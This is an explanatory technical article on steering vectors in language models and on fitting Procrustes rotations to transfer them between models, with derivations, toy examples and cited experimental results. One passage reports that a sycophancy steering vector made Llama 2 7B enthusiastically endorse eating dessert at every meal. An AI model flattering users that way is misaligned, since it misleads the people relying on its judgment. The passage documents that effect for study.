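# Procrustes alignment of activation spaces and the transfer of steering vectors between models

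## Activation spaces, steering vectors and why coordinates differ

Procrustes alignment matches two sets of points by rotating one set onto the other. In research on neural networks, the points are activations, the lists of numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, and the two sets come from two networks that processed the same inputs. Researchers use the rotation to compare what the networks have learned and to transfer steering vectors between them. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Copying a steering vector unchanged from one model to another usually fails because the two models represent concepts in different internal coordinates. If the coordinates differ only by a rotation, the rotation that aligns the activations should also convert the vector to the other model's coordinates.

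### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into scores for the possible next tokens. An activation is the vector at a given layer and position. Its length, called the model's width, is 512 in Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and 1,600 in the larger GPT-2-XL.

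Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear projection and adds its result back through another. The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because a vector added at a middle layer stays in the sum, available to every later layer, unless one of them cancels it.

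### Making and adding a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, scaled the difference and added it to the activations on a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations were about weddings, compared with a baseline of about 2%.

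A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, one letter standing for the behaviour of interest and the other for its opposite. With h(x⁺) and h(x⁻) for the activations at that letter, and N pairs, the steering vector is

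v = (1/N) Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)].

This is the mean difference. To steer, one replaces the activation h at the chosen layer by

h' = h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose a toy model of width 2 gives two polite texts the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), with average (4, 2), and two rude texts (1, 2) and (1, 0), with average (1, 1). The mean difference is v = (3, 1). Steering with α = 0.5 then moves a new text's activation from (2, 2) to (3.5, 2.5).

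In Llama 2 13B Chat, the vector for corrigibility (acceptance of correction by humans) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at α = 1 and lowered it to 0.45 at α = −1. Adding the sycophancy vector moved the score in the wrong direction, from 0.63 to 0.60, although in the 7B model a strength of 2 drew enthusiastic agreement with a plan to eat dessert at every meal. Large multipliers degraded the text, and the steering effect peaked in a narrow band of layers, around layer 13 in the 7B model. Because any sufficiently large push disturbs a model, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares its steering vectors with random vectors of the same length.

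The mean difference is a fixed shift, so it suits a concept only if roughly the same shift works in every context. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links weak steering to contrast pairs whose individual differences point in conflicting directions. A vector that steers weakly in its original model is also a poor test of transfer, because there is little effect to transfer.

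### The same shape in different coordinates

The vector (3, 1) has a meaning only in the model whose activations produced it. Models can differ in width, and you cannot add a list of 512 numbers to a list of 1,600. Even models of equal width can use different coordinates, because training starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed, and little in the architecture ties a concept to a particular coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream together with every matrix that interacts with it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Two training runs can therefore reach the same arrangement of concepts in different orientations. Training does make some coordinates special in practice, an effect that *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes to the Adam optimiser.

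Call the earlier toy model A, and suppose model B has the same activations rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). When plotted, the two models' activations form clouds of the same shape. The polite texts are as far from the rude ones in B as in A, and turning A's plot 90 degrees anticlockwise lays it exactly over B's. But the coordinates differ. In B the polite average is (−2, 4), the rude average is (−1, 1), and the mean difference is (−1, 3).

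A's vector (3, 1) is at right angles to B's vector (−1, 3), so adding it to B's activations moves them no closer to politeness. It does move them along whatever else B represents in that direction. Applying the quarter turn to (3, 1) gives (−1, 3), the same vector that is computed from B's own activations. A is usually called the source model, B the target model, and (−1, 3) the native vector, which is the standard for judging vectors transferred from other models.

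Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the rotation between two models isn't known in advance. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted rotations between nine Pythia-70m models that differ only in their random seed. All nine have width 512, so a vector from one has the right number of entries to be used in another. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from rotations drawn uniformly at random, as one would expect if the models had no axes in common.

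### Probes, Gram matrices, CKA and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a direction w used to detect a concept. Its score on an activation h is the inner product w·h, which should be high for texts that contain the concept and low for the rest. In model A, the direction (3, 1) works as a probe for politeness, scoring 14 on the polite average and 4 on the rude one. If it is copied into model B without being rotated, it scores −2 on both.

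Using one direction for both probing and steering, as in this toy case, is common and somewhat misleading. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examined truthfulness and sentiment in three language models from different families. In all six combinations, the best probe was not the best steering direction, and directions nearer the mean difference steered better. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a rule that turns activations into scores. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also shows that a general linear change of coordinates transforms the two differently, although they transform alike under a rotation.

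A Gram matrix is the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors in a set. For the polite and rude averages, its entries are 20 and 2 (each vector with itself) and 6 (one with the other). These are the same in models A and B because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. The Gram matrix for n texts is n × n regardless of the model's width, so it can be used to compare models of different widths without a map between them.

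Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, turns that comparison into a single score. One subtracts the average activation in each model, computes the two Gram matrices K_A and K_B, and measures the cosine of the angle between them as if each were one long vector:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖).

The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional, so a rotation and a uniform rescaling match the models perfectly. In small samples, unrelated representations can score well above 0. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses a debiased version whose expected value for independent representations is 0. A high score below 1 may not reflect how well the models match along a steering vector, because the directions in which activations vary most dominate the inner products and the vector may lie elsewhere.

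A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation. In the best-known example, researchers increased a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model write about the bridge. SAEs depend on coordinates just as steering vectors do. When McCann applied an SAE from one Pythia seed to the activations of another, the reconstruction at most layers was worse than guessing the average activation every time.

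### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector to change a concept assumes that the concept corresponds to a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popular form of this idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which held that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. The strong version, that all features are represented this way, has known counterexamples. GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric layers.

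The weak version is that some features are directions. Researchers have found directions for many features, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places, but Lee and colleagues object that the claim is too loose to falsify easily and that success in one model doesn't guarantee success in another. Whether a feature appears as a direction also depends on how it is defined. In a network that had learned the board game Othello, probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

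Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and transfer depends mainly on the claim that a concept is a displacement that can be added to an activation. This must hold for the given concept in both the source and target models. For example, a rotation would map a circle of weekdays into another model intact, but no single added vector moves every day to the next one in either model.

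### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Whether two models share a shape at all is a separate question. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities, such as text or images, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". One proposed cause is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models have fewer ways to differ as they become more general.

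Huh and colleagues describe each representation by its inner products, which removes the choice of coordinates. To compare two models, they mainly measure how much their nearest neighbours overlap. For each input, they list the k closest inputs in each model and count how many appear on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar neighbourhoods. On Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models matched vision models more closely.

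In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued that part of this trend is an artefact of model size. The CKA score that unrelated representations get by chance grows with the ratio of width to the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing between inputs many times, repeating the whole analysis each time, including the search over layers, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

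Across 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 image–caption pairs, this correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after the best rotation, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis and acknowledge that similarity scores have no ground-truth scale.

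The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a trend in CKA, because the chance level of that maximum varies between models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the paper compared fixed layers, at mid depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. It concludes that global convergence "remains open", which seems fair on the evidence so far.

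The dispute matters for steering because a rotation preserves every distance, so transfer by rotation requires more than shared neighbourhoods. If two models shared only neighbourhoods, the best rotation might put a concept in the right region and still get the direction from one concept to another wrong. However, these correlations describe a trend across models of different sizes, mostly between vision and language. They do not measure how closely two particular language models match, and a pair can match well whether or not larger models match better.

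A rotation is also a very restrictive map, because it cannot stretch one direction relative to another and the same rotation must apply to every concept. The orthogonal Procrustes map is the rotation that best fits the two models' activations on the same inputs. Even if the fit is good, the target's later layers may not respond to the rotated vector as they do to the target's own steering vector. The open questions are therefore how much of the difference between two models is only a rotation, and whether undoing that rotation preserves a steering vector's effect.

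## How the rotation is fitted and applied to a steering vector

To find the rotation between two models, researchers run both on the same inputs and record one activation per input from each. The source model's activations become the rows of a matrix X and the target model's the rows of a matrix Y, in the same order, so that row 5 of X and row 5 of Y come from the same input. With n inputs and two models of width d, both matrices are n × d. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the d × d orthogonal matrix R that minimises

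‖XR − Y‖²,

the sum of the squared distances between the rotated source activations and their partners in the target. A matrix R is orthogonal if RᵀR equals the identity matrix I, which means that multiplying by R preserves all lengths and angles. Since activations are rows here, R multiplies from the right, and a steering vector v from the source model becomes vR in the target.

The method is named after Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. Crosilla's *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences* traces it to factor analysis, a statistical technique that explains many measurements by a few hidden variables. The method later became a popular way to compare shapes. Peter Schönemann published the solution below in 1966.

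### Deriving the solution

The squared size of a matrix, ‖A‖², is the trace of AᵀA, where the trace (tr) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Expanding the square gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖XR‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY) + ‖Y‖².

A rotation doesn't change the length of any row, so ‖XR‖² equals ‖X‖² for every R, and the last term doesn't contain R. Only the middle term depends on the rotation, and because it is subtracted, the distance is smallest when tr(RᵀM) is largest, where M = XᵀY. Each entry of M measures how strongly one coordinate of the source varies together with one coordinate of the target.

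The next step uses the singular value decomposition, or SVD, which factors any matrix as M = UΣVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal, and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, the singular values. The columns of U are directions in the source and the columns of V are directions in the target. The first pair of columns covaries most strongly, the second pair comes next, and so on. Moving a factor from the end of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so

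tr(RᵀM) = tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(VᵀRᵀUΣ) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + … + σ_d z_dd,

where Z = VᵀRᵀU. As a product of orthogonal matrices, Z is itself orthogonal, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The sum therefore cannot exceed σ₁ + … + σ_d, and it reaches that value when Z = I. Solving VᵀRᵀU = I for R gives

R = UVᵀ.

This matrix maps each column of U to the matching column of V. It keeps the pairing of directions in M but drops the singular values, which would stretch some directions more than others. The remaining squared error is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_d). The fit takes one matrix product and one SVD, with no gradient descent and no settings to tune.

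### A worked example

Suppose that three texts have the activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1) in model A and (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2) in model B. These are the rows of X and Y. The top left entry of XᵀY multiplies A's first coordinates (2, 0, −2) by B's first coordinates (0, −1, 1) and adds the products, which gives −2. The full matrix, written row by row, is

XᵀY = [[−2, 8], [−2, 2]].

Its singular values are 5 + √13 and 5 − √13, about 8.61 and 1.39, and multiplying U by Vᵀ gives

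R = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]].

The fitted rotation is the anticlockwise quarter turn from the previous section. The fit is exact because ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are both 10 and the singular values sum to 10, so the remaining error is 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0. The rotation maps a steering vector (1, 1) computed in model A to (−1, 1) in model B.

In two dimensions, one can check the answer without an SVD. For a rotation by θ, the trace is 10 sin θ, which is largest at 90 degrees.

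### Reflections

An orthogonal matrix either is a proper rotation, with determinant 1, or includes a reflection, with determinant −1. The formula R = UVᵀ gives whichever fits better. In the example, it gives a proper rotation, since the best reflection reaches a trace of only 7.21 and leaves a squared error of about 5.6.

Biochemists who superimpose two protein structures have to exclude reflections, since the mirror image of a molecule can be a different molecule. They use the Kabsch algorithm, which MathWorld describes as the same construction with one correction:

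R = UDVᵀ, with D = diag(1, …, 1, det(UVᵀ)).

If UVᵀ is already a proper rotation, D is the identity. Otherwise the last entry of D is −1, which reverses the direction with the smallest singular value. Reversing this direction adds the least squared error, four times its singular value.

Activation spaces have no preferred handedness, so a fit can include reflections. Flipping the sign of one coordinate of the residual stream, along with every weight that reads or writes it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, just as rotating the stream and its weights together does. Murphy and Brostow, for instance, allow reflections in their fits, and "rotation" below includes reflections.

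### What a rotation cannot express

Tripling the second coordinate of every activation in model B changes the rows of Y to (0, 6), (−1, 0) and (1, −6). The two models still match perfectly under a linear map, a quarter turn followed by a stretch, which sends the steering vector (1, 1) to its true image, (−1, 3). But a rotation cannot stretch, so it cannot reproduce this map. The new XᵀY is [[−2, 24], [−2, 6]], and the best rotation turns by about 81 degrees instead of 90, sending (1, 1) to roughly (−0.84, 1.14). This vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the true image, an error of 18 degrees.

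The same fit is less accurate for other vectors. The vector (1, −1) should become (1, 3), but the fitted rotation sends it to (1.14, 0.84), which has a cosine of 0.82 with the correct result. The error depends on how the vector lies relative to the stretched direction, so you can't tell from a single score for the quality of the fit how accurately a particular steering vector will transfer.

The rotated vector is also too short. Its length is still that of (1, 1), about 1.41, and the true image has length 3.16. Crosilla credits Schönemann and Carroll (1970) with an extension that fits a scale factor s along with the rotation. The best rotation stays the same, and the best factor is

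s = (σ₁ + … + σ_d) / ‖X‖².

With s = 2.63, the transferred vector becomes (−2.2, 3). Its length is now closer to the true one, but its direction is still 18 degrees off because s scales every direction equally. The factor also shrinks when two models match poorly, since the singular values are then smaller relative to ‖X‖². A more flexible linear map, such as the ridge map, would recover the stretch, but it overfits more easily on limited data.

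### Models of different widths

Most pairs of models differ in width. If the source has width d_A and the target d_B, then XᵀY is a d_A × d_B matrix. It still has an SVD, with min(d_A, d_B) pairs of singular vectors, and UVᵀ is a map of the same shape.

When the target space has more dimensions than the source, the map has orthonormal rows, meaning that each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The map preserves the length of every source vector, and the derivation above still holds. For example, the map [[0, 1, 0], [−1, 0, 0]] sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1, 0). The vectors it transfers lie only in a two-dimensional subspace of the three-dimensional target.

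When the target space is narrower than the source space, the map has orthonormal columns and must discard some of the source. For example, the transpose of the earlier map sends (−1, 1, 5) to (1, 1), discarding the third coordinate. The derivation now fails at its first step, because ‖XR‖² depends on what R discards. In *A Procrustes problem on the Stiefel manifold*, Eldén and Park derived conditions that a minimum must satisfy, but no formula for it. Researchers who use UVᵀ here are therefore maximising the trace, which is no longer equivalent to minimising the distance. Their map is the transpose of the exact solution to the reverse problem, which is to embed the narrow model's activations in the wide model's space.

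A vector can lose most of its length this way. For example, (−1, 1, 5) has length 5.2, but its image has length 1.4. Many transfer methods then rescale the vector, which hides the loss and amplifies whatever remains, so it is useful to record how much of the length was left before rescaling.

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* uses rectangular maps to transfer a different kind of object. A task vector is the change in a model's weights when it learns a task, that is, the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. For one layer this is a matrix τ_A that turns changes in the layer's input into changes in its output, so it needs two maps. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, fit a map T_in on the two models' inputs to the layer and a map T_out on their outputs.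 The transferred update is

τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in.

An input of the target model is a column vector here, so this expression applies from right to left. It converts the input to the source's coordinates, applies the source's update and converts the result back to the target's coordinates.

The method transferred updates for eight image classification tasks from one vision transformer to a wider one trained on different data. The wider model's average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.6% when the maps were fitted on a single batch of 32 images, and to 69.5% with 50 batches. Fine-tuning the wider model directly gave 90.4%, so the transfer with 50 batches achieved about a third of the gain from fine-tuning. A random update sent through the same maps added less than half a point. When updates were transferred from a wide model to a narrower one, where UVᵀ is no longer the least-squares solution,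 accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.8%, again about a third of the gain from fine-tuning. Losing the least-squares guarantee seems to matter little in practice, although the two experiments also differ in their models and training data.

### Fewer pairs than dimensions

The number of paired activations limits how much of the rotation the fit can determine. After centring, n pairs span at most n − 1 directions, so the rank of XᵀY, which is its number of nonzero singular values, is at most the smallest of d_A, d_B and n − 1. A singular value of zero multiplies its entry of Z by zero, so the error does not depend on that part of the rotation.

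Suppose two texts have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in model A, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in model B. Every best fit sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). But model A's activations don't vary along the second coordinate, so a fit can send the steering vector (0, 1) to (−1, 0) by a quarter turn or to (1, 0) by a reflection. Both fits match the data perfectly, but the resulting vectors would steer model B in opposite directions.

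At realistic sizes, many different rotations fit the data equally well. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) apply the same method between languages inside a single model. They fit a rotation from the activations on factual claims in Arabic, for example, to the activations on the same claims in English, and apply it to the activations on Arabic claims while the model judges whether they are true. They prove that with 750 claims and a width of 4,096, the equally good rotations form a family with about 5.6 million free parameters.

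At every fitted layer they examined, the directions spanned by the fitting claims contained, on average, at least 98.3% of the squared length of a new claim's centred activation. In Llama-3B, 12 of the 21 fitted rotations happened to include a reflection. Replacing all 21 with the equally good proper rotations closest to the identity changed the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a true claim above a false one, only from 0.8274 to 0.8277. Forbidding reflections does not worsen the fit in such a case, because the reversal can be made along a direction that the data do not constrain.

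These figures are for new claims of the same kind as the fitting claims, but a steering vector can be quite different. If the fitting texts are all short factual statements, a vector for politeness or refusal may lie largely in directions where the activations for those texts hardly vary. One can check this by projecting the vector onto the span of the centred source activations and computing the share of its squared length that remains after projection. A low share means that most of the transferred vector depends on arbitrary choices in the software rather than on the fitting data.

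A full SVD maps the free directions with an arbitrary rotation, so the transferred vector keeps its length but part of it is noise. A thin SVD that keeps only the directions with nonzero singular values removes that part. Murphy and Brostow use this thin SVD for transfers between language models and image classifiers. They fit each map on fewer than 600 class names, so no map can transfer more than 587 dimensions.

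Having few pairs also makes the fit look better than it is. A rotation can map two perpendicular vectors of equal length exactly onto any other two perpendicular vectors of that length, however they are paired, and random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Murphy and Brostow scale X and Y to unit size and report the sum of the singular values as a similarity, which is 1 for an exact rotation. In late layers, the similarity between language models was 0.77, but it was still 0.40 when they shuffled the pairs. A low error on the fitting data is therefore weak evidence, and the test has to use inputs or concepts that were not used in the fit.

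### Choosing inputs, positions and layers

The first step in a transfer is to choose the texts used to fit the rotation. Using the contrasting texts that produced the steering vector would ensure that the relevant direction varies, but it is close to circular. If the pairs match polite texts with polite texts and rude with rude, the fit aligns the two models' politeness vectors directly, and a successful transfer is weak evidence that the models share a wider geometry. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on neutral text without concept labels, so a transferred vector can work only if the general correspondence between the models also holds for the concept. That text must be varied enough to cover the vector's direction, for the reasons above.

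Murphy and Brostow fit their maps on words instead of texts. They compute each word's J-lens vector, the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to output that word, averaged over contexts. Between language models, they fit on 6,000 words and test on 300 others, none of which shares a stem with any word used in the fit. Otherwise, including "elephants" in the fit could make "elephant" easier to match in the test.

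Each text must supply one or more matching pairs of activations, with one activation in each pair from each model. If the models share a tokenizer, their activations can be paired token by token. Otherwise, the fifth token in one model may cover different text from the fifth token in the other. The usual remedies are to take the activation at the last token of the text or to average over all tokens, though averaging loses detail. Rinaldi and colleagues compared ways of pairing activations from vision transformers that cut an image into different numbers of patches. Averaging all patches raised accuracy on the target only from 67.4% to 68.2%. Resampling one grid of patches to the size of the other, which preserved each patch's place in the image, raised it to 73.3%.

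Checking the tokens before fitting the rotation can catch missing text. One of the tokenizers that Ahmad and colleagues first used silently dropped non-Latin script, which left all Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompts empty. They now convert every prompt to tokens and back and require the result to match the original exactly.

Models also differ in their number of layers, so researchers commonly pair layers by relative depth. Murphy and Brostow use layers 53% and 87% of the way through each language model, but for transfer from language models to image classifiers they pair a depth of 87% with one of 73%. Ahmad and colleagues instead fit the rotation on half of the fitting claims and choose the layer that gives the best verdicts on the other half. The chosen layers differ between languages even within one model. This search uses labels, so it must exclude the test data, even though the rotation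 itself needs no labels.

### Centring and normalising

Before fitting, one subtracts from each model's activations their average over the fitting inputs. With averages μ_A and μ_B, the full map from one model to the other is

h ↦ (h − μ_A)R + μ_B.

If we apply the map to two activations h₁ and h₂ and subtract the results, both averages cancel, leaving (h₁ − h₂)R. A steering vector is a difference of this kind, so the offset does not affect its transfer, though it does matter for transferring whole activations. Ahmad and colleagues obtained 43% of the full improvement with the shift alone and 74% with the rotation alone.

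Centring is still necessary for the fit. The activations in the worked example have an average of zero. Adding (4, 0) to all of them in both models leaves every displacement unchanged, but without centring, XᵀY becomes [[46, 8], [−2, 2]] and the best rotation turns by about 12 degrees instead of 90. The large shared average dominates the squared distances, so the fit mostly lines up the two averages rather than the differences between texts, on which steering depends.

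Rinaldi and colleagues centre the activations without storing them all. They add up XᵀY and the column sums batch by batch, then subtract n times the product of the averages, μ_Aᵀμ_B, so the memory needed depends on the widths of the models, not on the number of tokens.

Normalising a model's activations by dividing them all by one number does not change R, because it multiplies every singular value by the same factor. Normalising each activation to the same length does change R, because it stops a few very large activations from dominating the fit. It also gives every input equal weight, whether or not the length of its activation carried information.

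A few directions with very large variance can dominate in the same way. Murphy and Brostow found that removing the ten largest directions lowered the cosine between transferred and native vectors by 0.016, while whitening raised it by 0.095. The whitening method rescales each model's activations along that model's own axes until the variance is roughly equal in all directions, fits the rotation, and then undoes the target's rescaling. In the stretched example above, full whitening recovers the true image (−1, 3) exactly. But the combined map stretches as well as rotates, so its success is not evidence that two models differ only by a rotation.

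### Rotating, rescaling and tuning the strength

Once R is fitted, a single multiplication transfers the steering vector, v_B = v_A R. Rotating a mean difference gives the same result as rotating every activation and then taking the mean difference. The same matrix also converts a probe. With a general linear map, Sadeghi and Becker need the transpose of a second map, fitted from target to source, to convert a probe. They use the Procrustes map as a control because it needs only one matrix for both steering vectors and probes.

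Rotation preserves a vector's length, so the rotated vector may be far too short or too long for the target model. At the layers Ahmad and colleagues fitted, the distance between the average English activation and the average in another language was between about 3 and 10 in Llama-3B, and between 36 and 285 in Gemma-9B. A vector long enough to move an activation from one language to another in Llama-3B would therefore have very little effect in Gemma-9B. To correct for such differences, Murphy and Brostow keep only the direction of the rotated vector and set its length to the median length of the target's activations. When the target is a language model, they measure those lengths from the average activation.

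A strength of 1 then means a push about as large as a typical activation, which may be too weak or may ruin the text. Researchers tune the strength α on data separate from the test, because picking the best of many strengths on the test data inflates the result. The strength can also determine which method does better. Murphy and Brostow transferred vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, to make it name an object other than the one in the photo. At a strength of 0.05, the rotated vector succeeded in 72% of tests and the ridge map in 85%. When they tuned the strength for each method on 15 other classes of object, the rotation succeeded in 87% of tests at a strength of 0.08, while the ridge map kept 0.05 in most cases and succeeded in 84%.

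Some methods depend less on the choice of α than others. Rinaldi and colleagues chose α on labelled validation data for their main results. In a separate test, accuracy was similar with α fixed at 1, 1.5 and 2 (71.2%, 73.3% and 73.3%), which suggests that one could leave α at 1 when no labelled data are available.

### Comparing with native, random and shuffled vectors

Retention is the transferred vector's effect divided by the native vector's effect, so a perfect transfer has a retention of 1. In the Qwen3-VL experiment, the native vector succeeded in 99% of tests and the rotated vector in 87%, which gives a retention of 0.88. For a fair comparison, the native vector's strength should be tuned separately, and its effect must be large enough for the ratio to be meaningful.

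A random vector of the same length shows the effect of pushing the model in no particular direction. This control can be too easy to beat, because activations hardly vary along most directions in a high-dimensional space. A shuffled control is harder to beat. It pairs the source model's activation on each text with the target model's activation on a different text, fits a rotation as usual, and applies that rotation to the steering vector. The resulting vector tends to lie where the target's activations vary a great deal, as a properly transferred vector would. If it steers as well as the transferred vector, the correspondence between the models has contributed nothing.

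Ahmad and colleagues ran both kinds of control on their rotations between languages. Averaged over eight models and seven languages, the fitted rotation raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.853. A random rotation of matched size lowered it to 0.658, and a rotation fitted on shuffled claims lowered it to 0.621. These controls fall below the baseline because a wrong rotation scrambles the whole activation. A wrongly rotated steering vector only adds an irrelevant direction to the activation, so its effect should be near zero, which leaves a narrower margin between success and failure. An earlier version of their study used a single steering vector for each language, but it failed the shuffled control in four of six models, and they abandoned it.

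## The theory of when a rotation preserves an intervention

The Procrustes formula returns a rotation for any two sets of activations, even unrelated ones. Whether that rotation preserves a steering vector's effect depends on how the two models' coordinates are related. The simplest case is a single network written in two coordinate systems, because the correct map is known exactly.

### How steering vectors and probes change coordinates

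Suppose we replace every activation h (a column vector) at some layer of a network with Mh, where M is an invertible matrix, and change the neighbouring weights so that the outputs stay the same. A steering vector δ moves h to h + δ. In the new coordinates these two points are Mh and Mh + Mδ, so the steering vector becomes Mδ.

A probe w must keep giving the same scores. Its replacement w′ has to satisfy w′ᵀMh = wᵀh for every h, which requires

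w′ = M⁻ᵀw,

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. Sadeghi and Becker call these two rules the steering law and the probe law.

In the stretched example from the previous section, M sends (x, y) to (−y, 3x). The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (−1, 3), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1/3), 53 degrees away from the new steering vector. In the old coordinates, the probe gave the activation (2, 0) a score of 2. The new probe gives the same score to the new activation, (0, 6), while using (−1, 3) as the probe would give a score of 18.

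The two laws agree on direction only if M⁻ᵀv is a multiple of Mv for every vector v. Multiplying both by Mᵀ shows that every v must be an eigenvector of MᵀM, and only multiples of the identity have that property. So MᵀM = c²I, and M = cQ for an orthogonal matrix Q and a positive number c. A steering vector δ then becomes cQδ and a probe w becomes Qw/c, so the same rotation converts both, apart from length. If M stretches some directions more than others, some probes and steering vectors that were parallel before conversion will point in different directions afterward.

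The best vector for probing may still differ from the best vector for steering. If the activations for two classes of text are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the best linear probe is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary widely. A change of basis M turns Σ into MΣMᵀ and Δμ into MΔμ, so the best probe becomes M⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ, as the probe law requires. For a rotation, M⁻ᵀ = M, so the same matrix correctly converts both the best probe and the mean difference, and it preserves the angle between them.

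A gradient also follows the probe law. If g is the gradient of some output with respect to h, a small push δ changes that output by g·δ, and the converted gradient M⁻ᵀg and converted push Mδ have the same inner product. The J-lens vectors of Murphy and Brostow are averaged gradients, but researchers add them to activations as if they were displacements. This is harmless under a rotation, which maps the steepest direction in one basis to the steepest direction in the other. Under a stretch, converting a J-lens vector as a gradient gives a different result from converting it as a displacement.

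### Why normalisation rules out stretches

If transformer layers read the residual stream only through linear maps, one could absorb any invertible M into the weights, stretches included. But most transformers normalise the activation before each layer reads it. A common choice is RMSNorm, which rescales the activation to a fixed length:

n(h) = √d · h/‖h‖.

After normalisation, a learned gain multiplies each coordinate, but this step is linear, so it can be absorbed into the next weight matrix. Without the gain, rotating an activation, normalising it and rotating it back gives the same result as normalising alone. *SliceGPT* (2024) relies on this invariance to choose convenient coordinates before compressing a language model by deleting rows and columns of its weight matrices.

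Stretches fail because normalisation rescales activations of different lengths by different amounts. Suppose a stretch sends (x, y) to (x, 3y) and, for simplicity, normalisation rescales every vector to length 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) normalise to the same values before and after the stretch, so the only linear map that could take the new normalised activations back to the old ones is the identity. But (1, 1) normalises to (0.71, 0.71) before the stretch and (0.32, 0.95) after it, so no adjustment of the next weight matrix can undo the change for all three vectors.

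Murphy and Brostow prove the general statement. Suppose that some linear map T satisfies n(Mh) = T n(h) for every nonzero h. Substituting the formula for n and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

M⁻¹T h = (‖h‖ / ‖Mh‖) h.

Every h is an eigenvector of M⁻¹T, so the factor ‖h‖/‖Mh‖ must be the same for all h. M therefore multiplies every length by the same number c, and since lengths determine inner products, M = cQ with Q orthogonal. Implementations add a small constant inside the normalisation to avoid dividing by zero, which forces c = 1.

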